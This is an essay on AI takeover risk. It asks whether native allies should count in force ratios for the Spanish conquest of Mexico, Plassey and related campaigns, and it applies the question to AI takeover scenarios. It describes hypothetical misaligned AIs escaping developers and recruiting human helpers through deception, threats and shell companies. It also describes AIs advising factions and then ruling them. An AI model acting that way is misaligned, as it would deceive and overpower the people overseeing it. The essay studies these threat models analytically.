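# Whether human collaborators count as part of an AI's side in force-ratio arguments

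## Force ratios and two counts of the siege of Tenochtitlan

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Some researchers worry that such a system could bring about a takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power and people can no longer remove them. One common reason for doubt is that an AI would start with no army, no territory and little money, while several billion people already have all three.

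Some writers answer the doubt with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. In August 1521 Hernán Cortés, leading about a thousand Spaniards, captured Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Aztec Empire. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, treats this and two similar conquests as evidence that a small force with a modest advantage can occasionally overthrow a much larger power, and that a small AI might do the same. But tens of thousands of native warriors fought beside the Spaniards, and how alarming the comparison is depends a good deal on whether they count as part of Cortés's force.

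The force ratio is the size of one side in a conflict divided by the size of the other, usually counted in fighters. The capability edge is how much more effective one side is per member, through technology, skill, organisation or knowledge. In the crudest model of war, strength is numbers multiplied by effectiveness, so a side with a force ratio of 1 to 80 needs a capability edge of 80 to fight on even terms, while a side at 1 to 2 needs an edge of only 2. Real battles don't follow this model exactly, since most of a large army cannot reach the enemy on a narrow causeway, for example. But it is still true that the worse the ratio we assign to the winners, the more capability or luck their victory implies.

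### The campaign, 1519 to 1521

Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with about 500 men, defying his superior, the governor of Cuba. In a letter reproduced by the American Historical Association, he wrote that he set off inland on 16 August with 15 horses and 300 infantry. He came to Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy at war with the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan who led the empire. The Tlaxcalans first fought him on 2 September, according to Hassig (2016), but three weeks later their lords called off the fighting, invited the Spaniards into their capital and agreed to an alliance. HistoryNet reports that 2,000 Tlaxcalans, including porters, guides and cooks, were with Cortés when he entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November. Within days he had taken the Mexica ruler, Moctezuma, hostage and was trying to govern through him.

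The arrangement broke down in 1520. In May Cortés had to hurry to the coast to defeat a second Spanish force, which the governor had sent to arrest him. He then recruited the survivors. While he was away his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, massacred members of the Mexica nobility, and the city revolted. Cortés returned on 24 June, according to the World History Encyclopedia. Moctezuma died within days, and the Spaniards fought their way out by night with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala. Smallpox then swept the region and killed leaders on both sides. Over the following months Cortés and the Tlaxcalans won over or subdued most of the towns around the lake, including Texcoco, which had been a leading city of the empire. Shipwrights also built him thirteen small warships. The siege began on 30 May 1521, according to *El sitio de México-Tenochtitlan desde la perspectiva castellana* (Ríos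 Saloma 2021). Three columns advanced along the causeways that joined the island to the shore, the ships patrolled the lake, and the besiegers cut off the city's fresh water. Tenochtitlan surrendered on 13 August, after seventy-five days.

### Counting the attackers twice

The siege is the natural moment to count, since by then each side had gathered nearly everyone it could.

The Spanish number is reliable. When Cortés reviewed his men at the end of April, he counted just over 900, made up of 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and musketeers and a little over 700 other foot soldiers. His list of postings a few weeks later gives exactly 900, with 198 men in one column, 211 in the next, 191 in the third and 300 on the ships. Rounding up to 1,000 makes little difference. For the other forces there are only ranges. Modern accounts put the indigenous allies who fought alongside the Spaniards at anywhere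 from 50,000 to 200,000, and the warriors on the Mexica side at 80,000 to 300,000.

Let S be the number of Spaniards, A the number of native allies and D the number of defenders. The force ratio is S/D if only the Spaniards are counted, and (S + A)/D if everyone who fought on their side is. Using the ends of the ranges to calculate the worst and best cases for the attackers gives four results, two for each ratio.

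| Who counts as an attacker | Attackers | Defenders | Force ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards only, fewest defenders | 1,000 | 80,000 | 1 to 80 |
| Spaniards only, most defenders | 1,000 | 300,000 | 1 to 300 |
| Spaniards and fewest allies, most defenders | 51,000 | 300,000 | about 1 to 6 |
| Spaniards and most allies, fewest defenders | 201,000 | 80,000 | about 2.5 to 1 |

The attackers should have had no chance by the first count, but by the second the two armies were of the same order of size, and the attackers' may even have been larger.

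The last two rows differ by a factor of about 15, but they are precise enough for the present purpose. Whatever the true number of defenders, adding the allies multiplies the attackers' side by between 51 and 201. The choice of whom to count therefore changes the force ratio more than all the uncertainty about how many people there were.

### Where the figures come from

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few Spanish witnesses. Cortés described the siege in his third report to the emperor Charles V, which *Letters of Cortes* (1908) dates to 15 May 1522, nine months after the surrender. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who served in Alvarado's column, wrote his account decades later, as an old man. Both list the three columns that marched to the causeways in May 1521, so one can compare their lists.

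Cortés reports that Alvarado had more than 25,000 native warriors, Cristóbal de Olid more than 20,000 and Gonzalo de Sandoval more than 30,000. Díaz, whose figures Ríos Saloma reports, gives each of the three about 8,000. The totals are more than 75,000 and about 24,000 for the same army in the same month. Their counts of Spaniards are much closer. For Olid's column, Cortés lists 211 Spaniards and Díaz 215, but their counts of its native warriors differ by about 12,000.

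Part of the explanation is that musters listed Spaniards by name and company, while native warriors came under their own lords, in contingents that arrived, went home and came back. The number of allies also changed during the siege. A passage of the letter that Fitch (2004) reproduces describes more than 80,000 allies crossing a breach in one causeway early in the fighting. Cortés then reports another 50,000 from Texcoco, and more than 150,000 allies by the last days. Díaz recalled that nearly all the allies went home for about twelve days after a bad defeat, which would have put the force ratio on those days close to the Spaniards-only figure. An estimate of 200,000 is hard to assign to any single day, and some accounts give it as a total for all three years of the conquest.

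Cortés's own interests explain the rest. He had begun his expedition in disobedience and needed the emperor's approval, and large native armies helped his case because he presented each new ally as a vassal won for the Crown. A high count also helped him account for lost treasure. He gives the figure of 150,000 when explaining why 900 Spaniards could not stop the allies from plundering the city, and he goes on to say he had feared that the emperor would see little of its wealth. He was less generous in crediting the allies, claiming that the Mexica would not have feared them much without the Spaniards.

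The Royal Spanish Academy's edition of Díaz del Castillo (2011), *Historia verdadera de la conquista de la Nueva España*, explains that Díaz started writing in indignation at the official history by Francisco López de Gómara, whom Cortés had commissioned and who had never set foot in Mexico. Díaz complained that such historians would write eighty thousand as readily as eight thousand. He may well be the more sober witness on numbers, but he was writing on behalf of the ordinary soldiers, who felt that Cortés had taken the glory, and a smaller native army leaves more of the victory to them. The low modern figure of 50,000 allies matches what the Tlaxcalan captains reported on joining Cortés at Texcoco, and the Tlaxcalans had no motive to understate their contribution because they hoped for a share of the spoils.

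Later writers have had to rely largely on this material. Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* describes researchers now re-examining a story that comes mostly from Cortés, his soldiers and Gómara. Reference works repeat different figures from the same material. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives 80,000 allies against 100,000 to 300,000 warriors. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian and worked at first from encyclopaedia articles, gives 80,000 to 200,000 against 80,000 to 300,000.

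The defenders' total is the least reliable number, since nobody on the Spanish side could count the troops inside the enemy's city. Kokotajlo puts the population of Tenochtitlan at over 200,000. If so, 300,000 warriors would exceed the city's entire population, and the figure could only be right if huge numbers came from elsewhere. Men of fighting age might make up a quarter of a population, which suggests about 50,000 from the city itself, before subtracting smallpox victims and adding help from loyal towns. This rough check is no substitute for evidence, but it makes the bottom of the range look more believable than the top.

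If one distrusts Cortés entirely and accepts Díaz's count of 24,000 allies, the ratio of attackers to defenders is about 1 to 3 against 80,000 defenders and 1 to 12 against 300,000. These odds are poor, but far better than 1 to 80. Specialists largely agree that the Spaniards needed the allies. Ríos Saloma holds that the final assault was possible only with the support of thousands of them. Noticonquista (2021), a site on the conquest from Mexico's national university, goes further and states that without those troops the Spaniards would probably never even have reached Tenochtitlan.

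### Allies who change sides

Adding the allies to the attackers' total doesn't capture their full effect on the force ratio, because some of them might otherwise have defended the city. The Tlaxcalans were already enemies of the Mexica, so their warriors add to A and leave D unchanged. Texcoco had belonged to the empire, so a Texcocan warrior who joined the besiegers adds one to A and, if he would otherwise have fought for Tenochtitlan, subtracts one from D.

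Warriors who change sides shift the ratio much more than warriors who join from outside the war. With 1,000 Spaniards, 75,000 allies and, for illustration, 150,000 defenders, the ratio of attackers to defenders is about 1 to 2. If 50,000 more warriors join the attackers from outside, it becomes 126,000 to 150,000, or about 1 to 1.2. If those 50,000 come from the defenders instead, it becomes 126,000 to 100,000, and the attackers outnumber the defenders. Cortés describes a Texcocan reinforcement of 50,000 men, although Texcoco had split and not all of them would have fought for the Mexica. Some communities also defected to the city. In the passage that Fitch reproduces, seven on the lake, including Xochimilco and Iztapalapa, had left the Spanish side to join it. Several of them later switched back.

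### From native allies to an AI's helpers

A misaligned AI might also have people working for it, knowingly or unknowingly. A knowing helper works for an AI's ends and knows that an AI is directing or benefiting from the work. An unknowing helper serves an AI's ends without realising it, such as a machinist who fills an order that an AI has placed through a shell company.

The Tlaxcalans resemble knowing helpers. They could see whom they were fighting beside, and they had their own reasons for wanting the Mexica beaten, even if they did not foresee that the Spaniards would later break their treaties and rule them too. None of the warriors at the siege obviously corresponds to the machinist, who helps without knowing it. This affects the count because a warrior at Tenochtitlan could fight in only one army at a time, while an unknowing helper could be counted on both sides. He could do a job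 for the AI while considering himself one of the defenders (the people and any AI systems on their side who resist the takeover) and being ready to act as one. He might also stop working for the AI as soon as he found out.

An argument about AI can consistently use either count, as long as it applies the same one to the siege and to the AI. If only the Spaniards count, Tenochtitlan is a case of a force beating at least eighty times its number, and the matching figure for an AI would include only its own copies and machines. If everyone who fought counts, the siege was a contest between roughly comparable armies, and an AI in Cortés's position would first have to gather a comparable following. An argument that takes the 1 to 80 ratio from the siege and also credits the AI with human helpers is inconsistent, because that ratio leaves out the Spaniards' own helpers.

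## The case for counting the invaders alone

Kokotajlo wrote his essay to counter an argument he had heard from several people, including the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. According to this argument, one party needs more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. It would therefore have to start as something like a major state or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while, and an AI that first appears in one laboratory would be unlikely to do either. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo calls this a simplistic model of conquest and offers Cortés as a counterexample.

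### An army won along the way

Cortés landed with about 500 men and ended with tens of thousands. Someone who thinks a conqueror needs superior power can reply that Cortés had it, since by May 1521 his coalition was a match for the defenders. Kokotajlo can accept this, because his argument depends on Cortés lacking such power in 1519. The Spaniards got their native army by fighting and negotiating, and a theory of the conquest has to explain how they did so. Counting that army in their starting strength makes the conquest look unsurprising only because it takes this surprising success for granted.

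Kokotajlo uses Cortés as an example of a weak start, which implies counting only the invaders, though he never states that rule. He doesn't play down the allies, who by his estimate made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. He puts the force that landed at about a thousandth of Tenochtitlan's troops. His own figures, 500 against 300,000, give a ratio of 1 to 600, but the exact number hardly matters to him.

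If we leave out everyone Cortés recruited during the campaign, we also have to leave out some of the Spaniards. The roughly 1,000 at the siege included men from the expedition that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. This argument should therefore compare the force of 1519 with everyone who might have opposed it, rather than use the 1 to 80 ratio, which counts the Spaniards of 1521.

In the talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey, which could explain how so small a force grows so much. A conqueror gets people to obey partly by defeating rivals and partly by becoming a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and beaten rivals can become allies themselves, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than all possible enemies at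 once.

Kokotajlo had said that, given their equipment, he would have expected the conquistadors to beat perhaps ten times their number, but they defeated empires about 10,000 times bigger. He wondered whether some multiplier could explain the gap. A commenter on the talk suggested that conquest might behave more like an epidemic: once the conqueror's advantage passes a threshold, the size of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on how large the advantage is. Kokotajlo agreed and gave up on the multiplier.

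In a toy model, a force of size F is multiplied by r in each round of fighting and bargaining, so after n rounds it numbers F × rⁿ. With r = 2, a force of 500 needs a little over seven rounds to reach the 75,000 allies that Cortés reported in May 1521. A force of 5,000 needs just under four, so starting ten times larger saves only three or four rounds. If r is below 1, the force shrinks however large it was to begin with. In this model the initial force ratio matters much less than r, which depends on how much the newcomers have to offer and how many people are willing to join them.

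The real campaign was less smooth than that. Tlaxcala took the Spaniards in after the worst defeat of the war, which can't be explained only by victories attracting allies. Another commenter asked why nobody has ever conquered the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that empires become harder to hold together as they grow, because messages travel further, more languages are involved, and a weaker and more distant enemy does less to unite the rulers. A third participant estimated that large premodern empires levelled off at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. So r tends to fall as a conqueror grows, and Cortés's campaign is evidence only about the early rounds. Kokotajlo expects AIs to coordinate well, which would help in the later rounds, but the Mexican case provides no evidence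 for or against that.

### People with AI advisers

For AI, the argument suggests a war between people in which one side has AI advisers, rather than a war between people and machines. In the conflict Kokotajlo imagines, the advised side wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, using those who obey them to put down revolts by those who don't. The AI needs to be about as far ahead of its opponents in cunning and experience as Cortés was of his, and to have better software for military intelligence, persuasion and the control of weapons, but it doesn't need miraculous technology.

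The edge in Kokotajlo's comparison was useful but limited. Asked about Spanish armour after the talk, he said that many of the soldiers swapped their metal armour for the local cloth kind, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. He thought that similar but better equipment was enough when combined with good tactics and diplomacy.

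The researcher Carl Shulman made the same comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He described the Spaniards as the core of a coalition of groups already disaffected with Aztec rule, and said they gradually subjugated those groups too. He thought it plausible that human factions, each acting in its own interest, would do much of the work of subjugating humanity for an AI, and more plausible because something similar had happened before.

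Shulman also pointed out that an AI which makes its allies more capable needs fewer of them. On a crude model that multiplies numbers by effectiveness, matching 150,000 defenders takes 150,000 allies of equal quality but only 15,000 who are ten times as effective. He recalled that in the initial invasions of the Iraq wars, American forces inflicted roughly 100 casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were accurate. A casualty ratio is a poor measure of effectiveness per soldier, since it also depends on surprise, air power and how long the losing side keeps fighting, but the general point holds. This differs from Mexico, where Cortés mostly kept his horses and guns in Spanish hands. An AI adviser would make its allies themselves more effective, and it could withdraw its advice from any who became inconvenient.

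The choice of whom to count is less neutral than it may seem, because the strength of a fighter with an AI adviser comes partly from the AI and partly from the fighter. It is reasonable to leave such people out of the AI's starting force, since it hasn't recruited them yet, but an account of how the AI wins should include them because it wins through their fighting.

### Disease and disarray

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, was the most persistent critic in the discussion under the 2020 essay. He objected that the essay had mentioned smallpox only in passing. In his reading of the historians, American societies fell mainly because they had no immunity to European diseases, and the invaders' technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He accepted that small groups with modest advantages have sometimes conquered large regions, but denied that those advantages were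 often enough by themselves.

Kokotajlo replied that if disease removed 90 per cent of an empire's strength, the claim that a small force can conquer a region 10,000 times its size would become a claim that it can conquer one 1,000 times its size in a period of disruption. He found that almost as worrying. Barnett answered that strength doesn't fall in proportion to population. He argued that a society that has lost nine tenths of its people has no working chain of command and has more or less ceased to be a civilisation.

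The 90 per cent figure is too high for Mexico in 1521. It covers the many epidemics of the following century, and Barnett later cited 40 per cent for the Aztecs. Smallpox also changed the force ratio less than the deaths might suggest, because it killed the allies as well as the defenders. If it killed the same share of both, the ratio that counts everyone barely moved, and only the ratio that counts the Spaniards alone improved. If 80,000 defenders remained after a loss of 40 per cent, there would have been about 133,000 without the epidemic, and the Spaniards would have faced odds of 1 to 133 instead of 1 to 80.

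Barnett's point about command is harder to dismiss. Tlaxcala, the first and most important ally, joined Cortés in September 1519, about a year before smallpox reached central Mexico, and he seized Moctezuma that November. Disease had no part in either event. But most of the towns around the lake joined him after the epidemic, which had killed many of their lords, and according to Spanish accounts, Cortés decided who should succeed some of the dead. The later growth of the coalition therefore probably owed a good deal to smallpox.

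Kokotajlo added a caveat to the essay saying that the lesson held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three history books. His more considered reply was that a conqueror needs only a local faction willing to join an outsider against whoever is in charge, not a catastrophe. Civil wars, unrest and rivalries between great powers are common, and all of them produce such factions.

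His other two cases give him some support. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, so his conquest can't be used to separate the two explanations. Afonso de Albuquerque's case is more useful. He seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the years up to 1513 with about a thousand Portuguese at a time, against opponents who had more cannon than he did in several battles. Kokotajlo says that plague and civil war played no part, but that local allies were crucial. Barnett replied that taking ports is a much smaller feat than taking an empire. He was right about most of the ports, though Malacca was a city-state with a population far larger than Albuquerque's force.

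There are also counterexamples. The Portuguese conquered nothing of note in Japan or China. Although French nobles repeatedly changed sides during the Hundred Years War, no band of a few hundred foreigners ended up ruling France. Kokotajlo attributed this to France having about the same technology and knowledge as its neighbours. When asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, but said he didn't know the full record elsewhere. Without that record, we can't tell how often a small force with a modest advantage succeeds, and the essay claims only that it happens occasionally.

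Willing factions do seem common enough for Kokotajlo's purpose, and he is right that they don't require a plague. But his reply makes them a condition of success. It therefore supports only the claim that a small force with a modest edge can take over a society where other people are prepared to fight for it, which is weaker than the summary of his essay suggests. Barnett then asked what would have put the world into such a state by the time a dangerous AI appeared, and whether that deserved the attention instead. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI might cause the disruption itself. That is possible, but the AI would then need an ability Cortés never had, since he didn't plan the epidemic.

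### Who was using whom

Another commenter proposed that the alliance was mutual exploitation. On this view, the Tlaxcalans and others joined Cortés because they saw in him a new way to defeat Tenochtitlan. Some party had to lose the struggle for power that followed, and they did. If this is right, it is misleading to call the native army a product of the Spaniards' advantage, because the Tlaxcalans could equally be said to have recruited the 500 Spaniards.

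Kokotajlo had anticipated part of this by asking why the Spaniards manipulated local factions and not the other way around. The Spaniards were badly divided too. Cortés was in rebellion against the governor of Cuba, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of conquering Peru. Kokotajlo asks why no ambitious local ruler allied with one Spanish faction, used it to destroy the other and came out on top. He thinks the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic skill is part of the answer, but that most of it is something else, which he doesn't identify.

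In the discussion, one participant suggested that language made it hard for anyone to approach the Spaniards separately, because most communication went through a single interpreter, the Nahua woman known as La Malinche. Another thought that a few hundred men of similar background were easier to keep together than an empire of resentful subjects. Kokotajlo objected that there had been plenty of openings, with some Spaniards captured, some cut off and some fighting one another. In at least one case somebody did try. Bernal Díaz reports that Moctezuma, while Cortés was holding him hostage, exchanged messages and gifts with Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to arrest Cortés. The attempt failed because Cortés beat Narváez in a night attack, partly through skill and partly through luck, but it weakens the idea that the locals never thought of dividing the invaders.

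Kokotajlo's other test is a thought experiment in which Cortés finds 500 local warriors, gives them all his equipment, trains them to use it expertly and leaves. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered all of Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He concludes that equipment wasn't enough, and that the Spaniards must also have had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests in places like the Canary Islands.

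The experiment is less decisive than it appears, because 500 local warriors would have belonged to one of the local powers. Five hundred Tlaxcalans with horses and steel would have had a state and an army behind them from the first day, and they might well have taken Tenochtitlan. But they would have found it harder to rule the rest of Mexico, since Texcoco and the other towns would have been submitting to an old rival, while the Spaniards belonged to no local party. A commenter similarly suggested that the allies probably didn't fear so small a group of outsiders in the long run. Kokotajlo saw a tension in this, since anyone strong enough to be worth having as an ally should also have been frightening as a future enemy. Still, being an outsider is a different advantage from cunning, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. An AI might also have the outsider's advantage if rival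 groups of people each thought of it as belonging to nobody.

Neither test shows that the Spaniards created the alliance. Tlaxcala had already been fighting the Mexica for decades. But it had not been able to win, so the Spaniards' arrival does seem to explain the timing.

### Plassey, 1757

Barnett thought India was a poor precedent, because Europeans conquered it centuries later, with a large technological lead and great fleets. Another commenter answered that the fleets resulted from the conquest, and pointed to the Battle of Plassey, which gave the British East India Company control of Bengal.

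Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, had captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive retook it early the next year, then joined a conspiracy that some of the nawab's own courtiers and bankers had begun. The conspirators planned to replace the nawab with Mir Jafar, one of his senior commanders. Histories usually put Clive's force at about 3,000 men, including some 2,100 sepoys, Indian soldiers in the Company's pay. The nawab had around 50,000. When the armies met on 23 June 1757, Mir Jafar and two other commanders kept their divisions out of the fighting, which left perhaps 12,000 men at most under loyal officers. The nawab fled, and about twenty of the Company's soldiers were killed.

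| Who counts at Plassey | Company's side | Nawab's side | Force ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans against the whole army | under 1,000 | 50,000 | about 1 to 50 |
| Europeans and sepoys against the whole army | 3,000 | 50,000 | about 1 to 17 |
| Europeans and sepoys against the loyal divisions | 3,000 | 12,000 | 1 to 4 |
| The same, with the conspirators' divisions added to the Company's side | 41,000 | 12,000 | about 3.4 to 1 |

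Mir Jafar's men didn't fight for the Company, so the last row overstates what the Company gained. The third row is the fairest description of the battle. An agreement with one commander removed tens of thousands of soldiers from the defence, most of whom had no say in it. Counting helpers by head would leave out almost all of this effect, because Mir Jafar's value lay in the troops he could hold back.

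The sepoys make it hard to count only the invaders. By 1757 they were part of the force Clive brought to the campaign, so they seem to belong to his starting strength. But if we start fifteen years earlier, when the Company had few such troops, they are something it acquired along the way, like Cortés's allies. Whether helpers are part of the starting force or part of the result depends on the date we choose, and the choice could be just as arbitrary for an AI. An AI that already has contractors and business partners when it turns against its developers starts from a different position than one that must find them afterwards.

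The events that followed fit the picture of advisers who become rulers. Mir Jafar took the throne and made payments in return, including £234,000 to Clive personally. The Company replaced him in 1760 when he proved unsatisfactory, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Indians still did most of the governing and soldiering.

### Recruited people in other takeover accounts

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) relies on the number of AIs rather than on human allies. He argues that systems with merely human-like skills would threaten civilisation if their population were comparable to humanity's, and he expects that the computers used to train the first such system could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. Against 8 billion people, 200 million copies would be 1 to 40 and 800 million would be 1 to 10, without counting any human allies. The AIs do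 recruit people, through deception, threats and sincere offers of better treatment later, but these allies provide cover and legal standing more than fighting strength. They rent servers and buy property in their own names, which makes it difficult for the authorities to notice an AI base. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, objects that his picture of AIs turning on their employer seems to leave out the likely geopolitics. This also matters for the count, since rival governments are the obvious candidates for the role Tlaxcala played for Cortés.

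Kokotajlo returned to the subject with several colleagues in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In the ending where AI takes over, nobody raises a human army for it. Officials and company leaders come to trust the AIs, and competition between the United States and China persuades both governments to let them build robot factories on a huge scale. By the time the AIs turn on humanity, they no longer need people. People contribute far more here than Karnofsky's allies do, but nearly all of them believe that the AI is working for their own side. The 2020 essay imagined factions fighting each other on AI advice, whereas in *AI 2027* the decisive help comes before any fighting starts, partly from the people who go on to lose.

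Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a third kind of story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI, Sable, escapes its developer, obtains money, and uses payment or manipulation to get people to do physical work until machines can replace them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a discussion in the book's online supplement, traces human promise-keeping partly to emotions that an alien mind need not share. Helpers in this story should therefore expect nothing once they are no longer useful. The Tlaxcalans did somewhat better, despite the broken treaties. The Spaniards had to govern through local elites for decades, and Tlaxcala kept a favoured status under their rule.

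## The case for counting everyone who fought

Kokotajlo treats the native army as something Cortés acquired on his way to Tenochtitlan, but many historians of the period say the states of central Mexico were already fighting one another when the Spaniards arrived and joined in. In that account, Cortés's men were one contingent among many, so there is no reason to start the count with them, and the attacking side includes everyone who fought on it.

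### A war already under way

The historian Matthew Restall gives the best-known version of this view in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). One of the seven is the myth of the white conquistador, the belief that a few hundred Europeans overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires mostly by themselves. This belief leaves out the native allies and the Africans, some enslaved and some free, who fought alongside the Spaniards. Restall instead describes "a native civil war resulting in an incomplete Spanish domination", as quoted in the study guide SuperSummary.

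"Civil war" is a loose term that fits Texcoco better than Tlaxcala, which had never been part of the empire. This makes no difference to the count, because in both cases most of the people on both sides were Mesoamericans with quarrels older than Cortés's landing.

Restall doesn't deny that the Spaniards had an edge, and he attributes their success to epidemic disease, native disunity and metal weapons working together. The art historian Samuel Edgerton, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), thought Restall underrated cavalry, against which the native armies had no effective defence. He also complained that few readers still believed the myths. Edgerton may be right about the horses, but they affect how much each Spaniard was worth in battle and don't change the number of allies.

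Michel Oudijk and Restall take the argument further in the opening chapter of *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), which Laura Matthew and Oudijk edited. They regard Tlaxcala's part in the siege as beyond dispute and focus more on how early and how widely native armies took part. While Cortés was still near the Gulf coast, before any war with the Mexica, 2,000 native soldiers outnumbered his company by five to one, and rulers along the route kept adding more. The totals are rough because Spanish writers often counted captains instead of men, and a captain could lead either 200 or 400 warriors. The forty captains from the coastal city of Cempoala could therefore mean 8,000 men or 16,000.

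Oudijk and Restall also suggest that the conquest came to follow the pattern by which the Mexica had built their own empire. Restall (2010), in *Perspectivas indígenas de la conquista de Guatemala*, explains that a small state could join an expanding power as a junior partner and so keep its standing, gain some protection and share in the next campaign. This helps answer Kokotajlo's question of why the Spaniards ended up directing the local factions and not the reverse. Local rulers already had a custom of joining rising powers, and if the Spaniards took that role, Cortés needed less diplomatic skill than the size of his following suggests.

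At least one native lord seems to have conquered territory for Spain while Cortés was marching in the opposite direction. In 1584 Don Joachín de San Francisco, the ruler of Tepexi in what is now the state of Puebla, told the Crown that Cortés had given his grandfather Matzatzin a lance, a sword and the title of captain, and that Matzatzin had gone south and taken as many as twenty towns before Tenochtitlan fell. About thirty witnesses supported his account.

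### What the native records were for

Don Joachín was asking for an exemption from tribute. Anyone who had taken part in a Spanish conquest could seek a reward by submitting a *probanza de mérito*, or proof of merit, which described what the applicant had done and sacrificed for the Crown. Spaniards used these files to ask for pensions, offices and grants of native labour. Native lords and town councils adopted the form too, especially in the second half of the sixteenth century, when many of them were losing privileges they had expected to keep. Between 1564 and 1578, Nahuas (speakers of Nahuatl, the main language of central Mexico) in Guatemala compiled an 800-page file of testimony on their part in the invasion to regain their tribute exemption. Matthew notes that they attached the royal edicts that had granted it.

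People writing for this purpose had good reason to claim unbroken loyalty, and some invented it. The rulers of Xochimilco, a town on the lake near Tenochtitlan, told the king in 1563 that they had never made war on Cortés and had saved the Spaniards from death a thousand times. But Cortés listed Xochimilco among the towns that helped the defenders during part of the siege. In 1571 the Tz'utujil Maya of Atitlán claimed that they alone had welcomed the Spaniards to highland Guatemala in peace. Restall compares this claim with the Spanish accounts and the annals of the neighbouring Kaqchikel Maya, which both describe a war that the Tz'utujil lost.

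The petitioners' troop numbers are more credible than their professions of loyalty. Pedro de Alvarado, Cortés's former deputy, invaded Guatemala in 1524. His first letter to Cortés from the campaign didn't mention any native troops, but his second mentioned in parentheses that he had 250 Spaniards and five or six thousand "friendly Indians". Xochimilco later claimed to have sent 2,500 men with him, Tehuantepec 2,000 and Tlaxcala 1,000. These total 5,500, which is within Alvarado's range. The match is partly luck, since other towns also sent men and the claims may not all refer to the same march. But the petitioners don't seem to have inflated their figures tenfold. Pedro González Nájera, a Spanish veteran who testified for them, put the total for the region at 7,000.

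In a letter of 1567, Tlaxcala's leaders counted only 20,000 soldiers for all the Spanish conquests in Mesoamerica. If that includes the siege of Tenochtitlan, it is less than half the number Cortés reported the Tlaxcalan captains as giving at the time, and close to Díaz's estimate of 24,000 for the whole native army. The letters from Xochimilco disagree with each other. In one, 2,500 men went to Guatemala and Honduras. In another, the town's authorities wrote that about 1,100 went to those places and two others, and that none came home.

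The painted histories should be read with the same care. Tlaxcalan artists produced the best known, the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, on a cotton sheet in about 1552. Later Diego Muñoz Camargo, a historian of mixed ancestry, sailed to Spain to present a related work, the *Historia de Tlaxcala*, to Philip II. In Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors*, the archaeologist David Carballo explains both as part of an effort to portray the Tlaxcalans as steadfast friends of Spain so that they could negotiate some autonomy. An illustration of the first meeting shows local people bringing Cortés turkeys and other food, but other sources, including Spanish accounts, describe several days of fighting. The Otomi, who lived on Tlaxcala's northern frontier and took part in that fighting, left their own version in the Huamantla Map, a 23-foot sheet of painted bark paper. It also shows people bringing supplies,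 but it includes bearded horsemen cutting off heads.

Spanish artists erred in the other direction. In a 1680s painting of the siege, the Tlaxcalans arrive at the back, after the Spaniards have done most of the fighting. Oudijk and Restall write that no historian today would defend that version. The Tlaxcalans may have exaggerated how willing and loyal they were, but their bias gives no reason to doubt that they were there in large numbers. Cortés and Díaz say so too, even though they wanted the credit for Spaniards.

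Some of the people in these counts had little choice about going. The survivors of one Nahua town, Quauhquechollan, recorded the Guatemalan campaign of 1527 on a large painted cloth, which *Conquered Conquistadors* (Asselbergs, 2004) brought to wider attention. Alvarado's brother Jorge held the town as an *encomienda*, a grant of native labour and tribute, so its lords had to send warriors with him, although they seem to have bargained for privileges in return. These men belong in the attackers' total because they fought, but it is harder to describe their presence as a native state's decision to join the war.

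### Guatemala and Peru

The campaigns that followed suggest that Mexico was not an exception, even if its empire was unusually hated and had an unusually strong neighbour. Historians estimate that in Guatemala at least 10 native warriors, and sometimes as many as 30, fought alongside each Spaniard. Alvarado's own figures give a ratio of between 20 and 24 to one.

| Force | Spaniards | Native allies | Allies per Spaniard |
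|---|---|---|---|
| Pedro de Alvarado in Guatemala, 1524 | 250 | 5,000 to 6,000 | 20 to 24 |
| Gonzalo de Alvarado at the fortress of Zaculeu, 1525 | 120 | 2,000 | about 17 |
| Siege of Cuzco, 1536, low count | 196 | 500 | about 2.5 |
| Siege of Cuzco, 1536, high count | 200 | 30,000 | 150 |

Local rulers also chose some of the targets. According to the Kaqchikel annals, Alvarado asked the Kaqchikel lords who their enemies were. They named the Tz'utujil, and five days later he set out to attack them. Matthew (2012), in *Memories of Conquest*, finds that native participation in these invasions undermines the idea of a Spanish conquest. Hundreds of the invaders from Mexico stayed on as colonists, and their descendants remembered the war with pride as a joint undertaking. She adds that this memory was selective and justified their superior position over the Maya around them.

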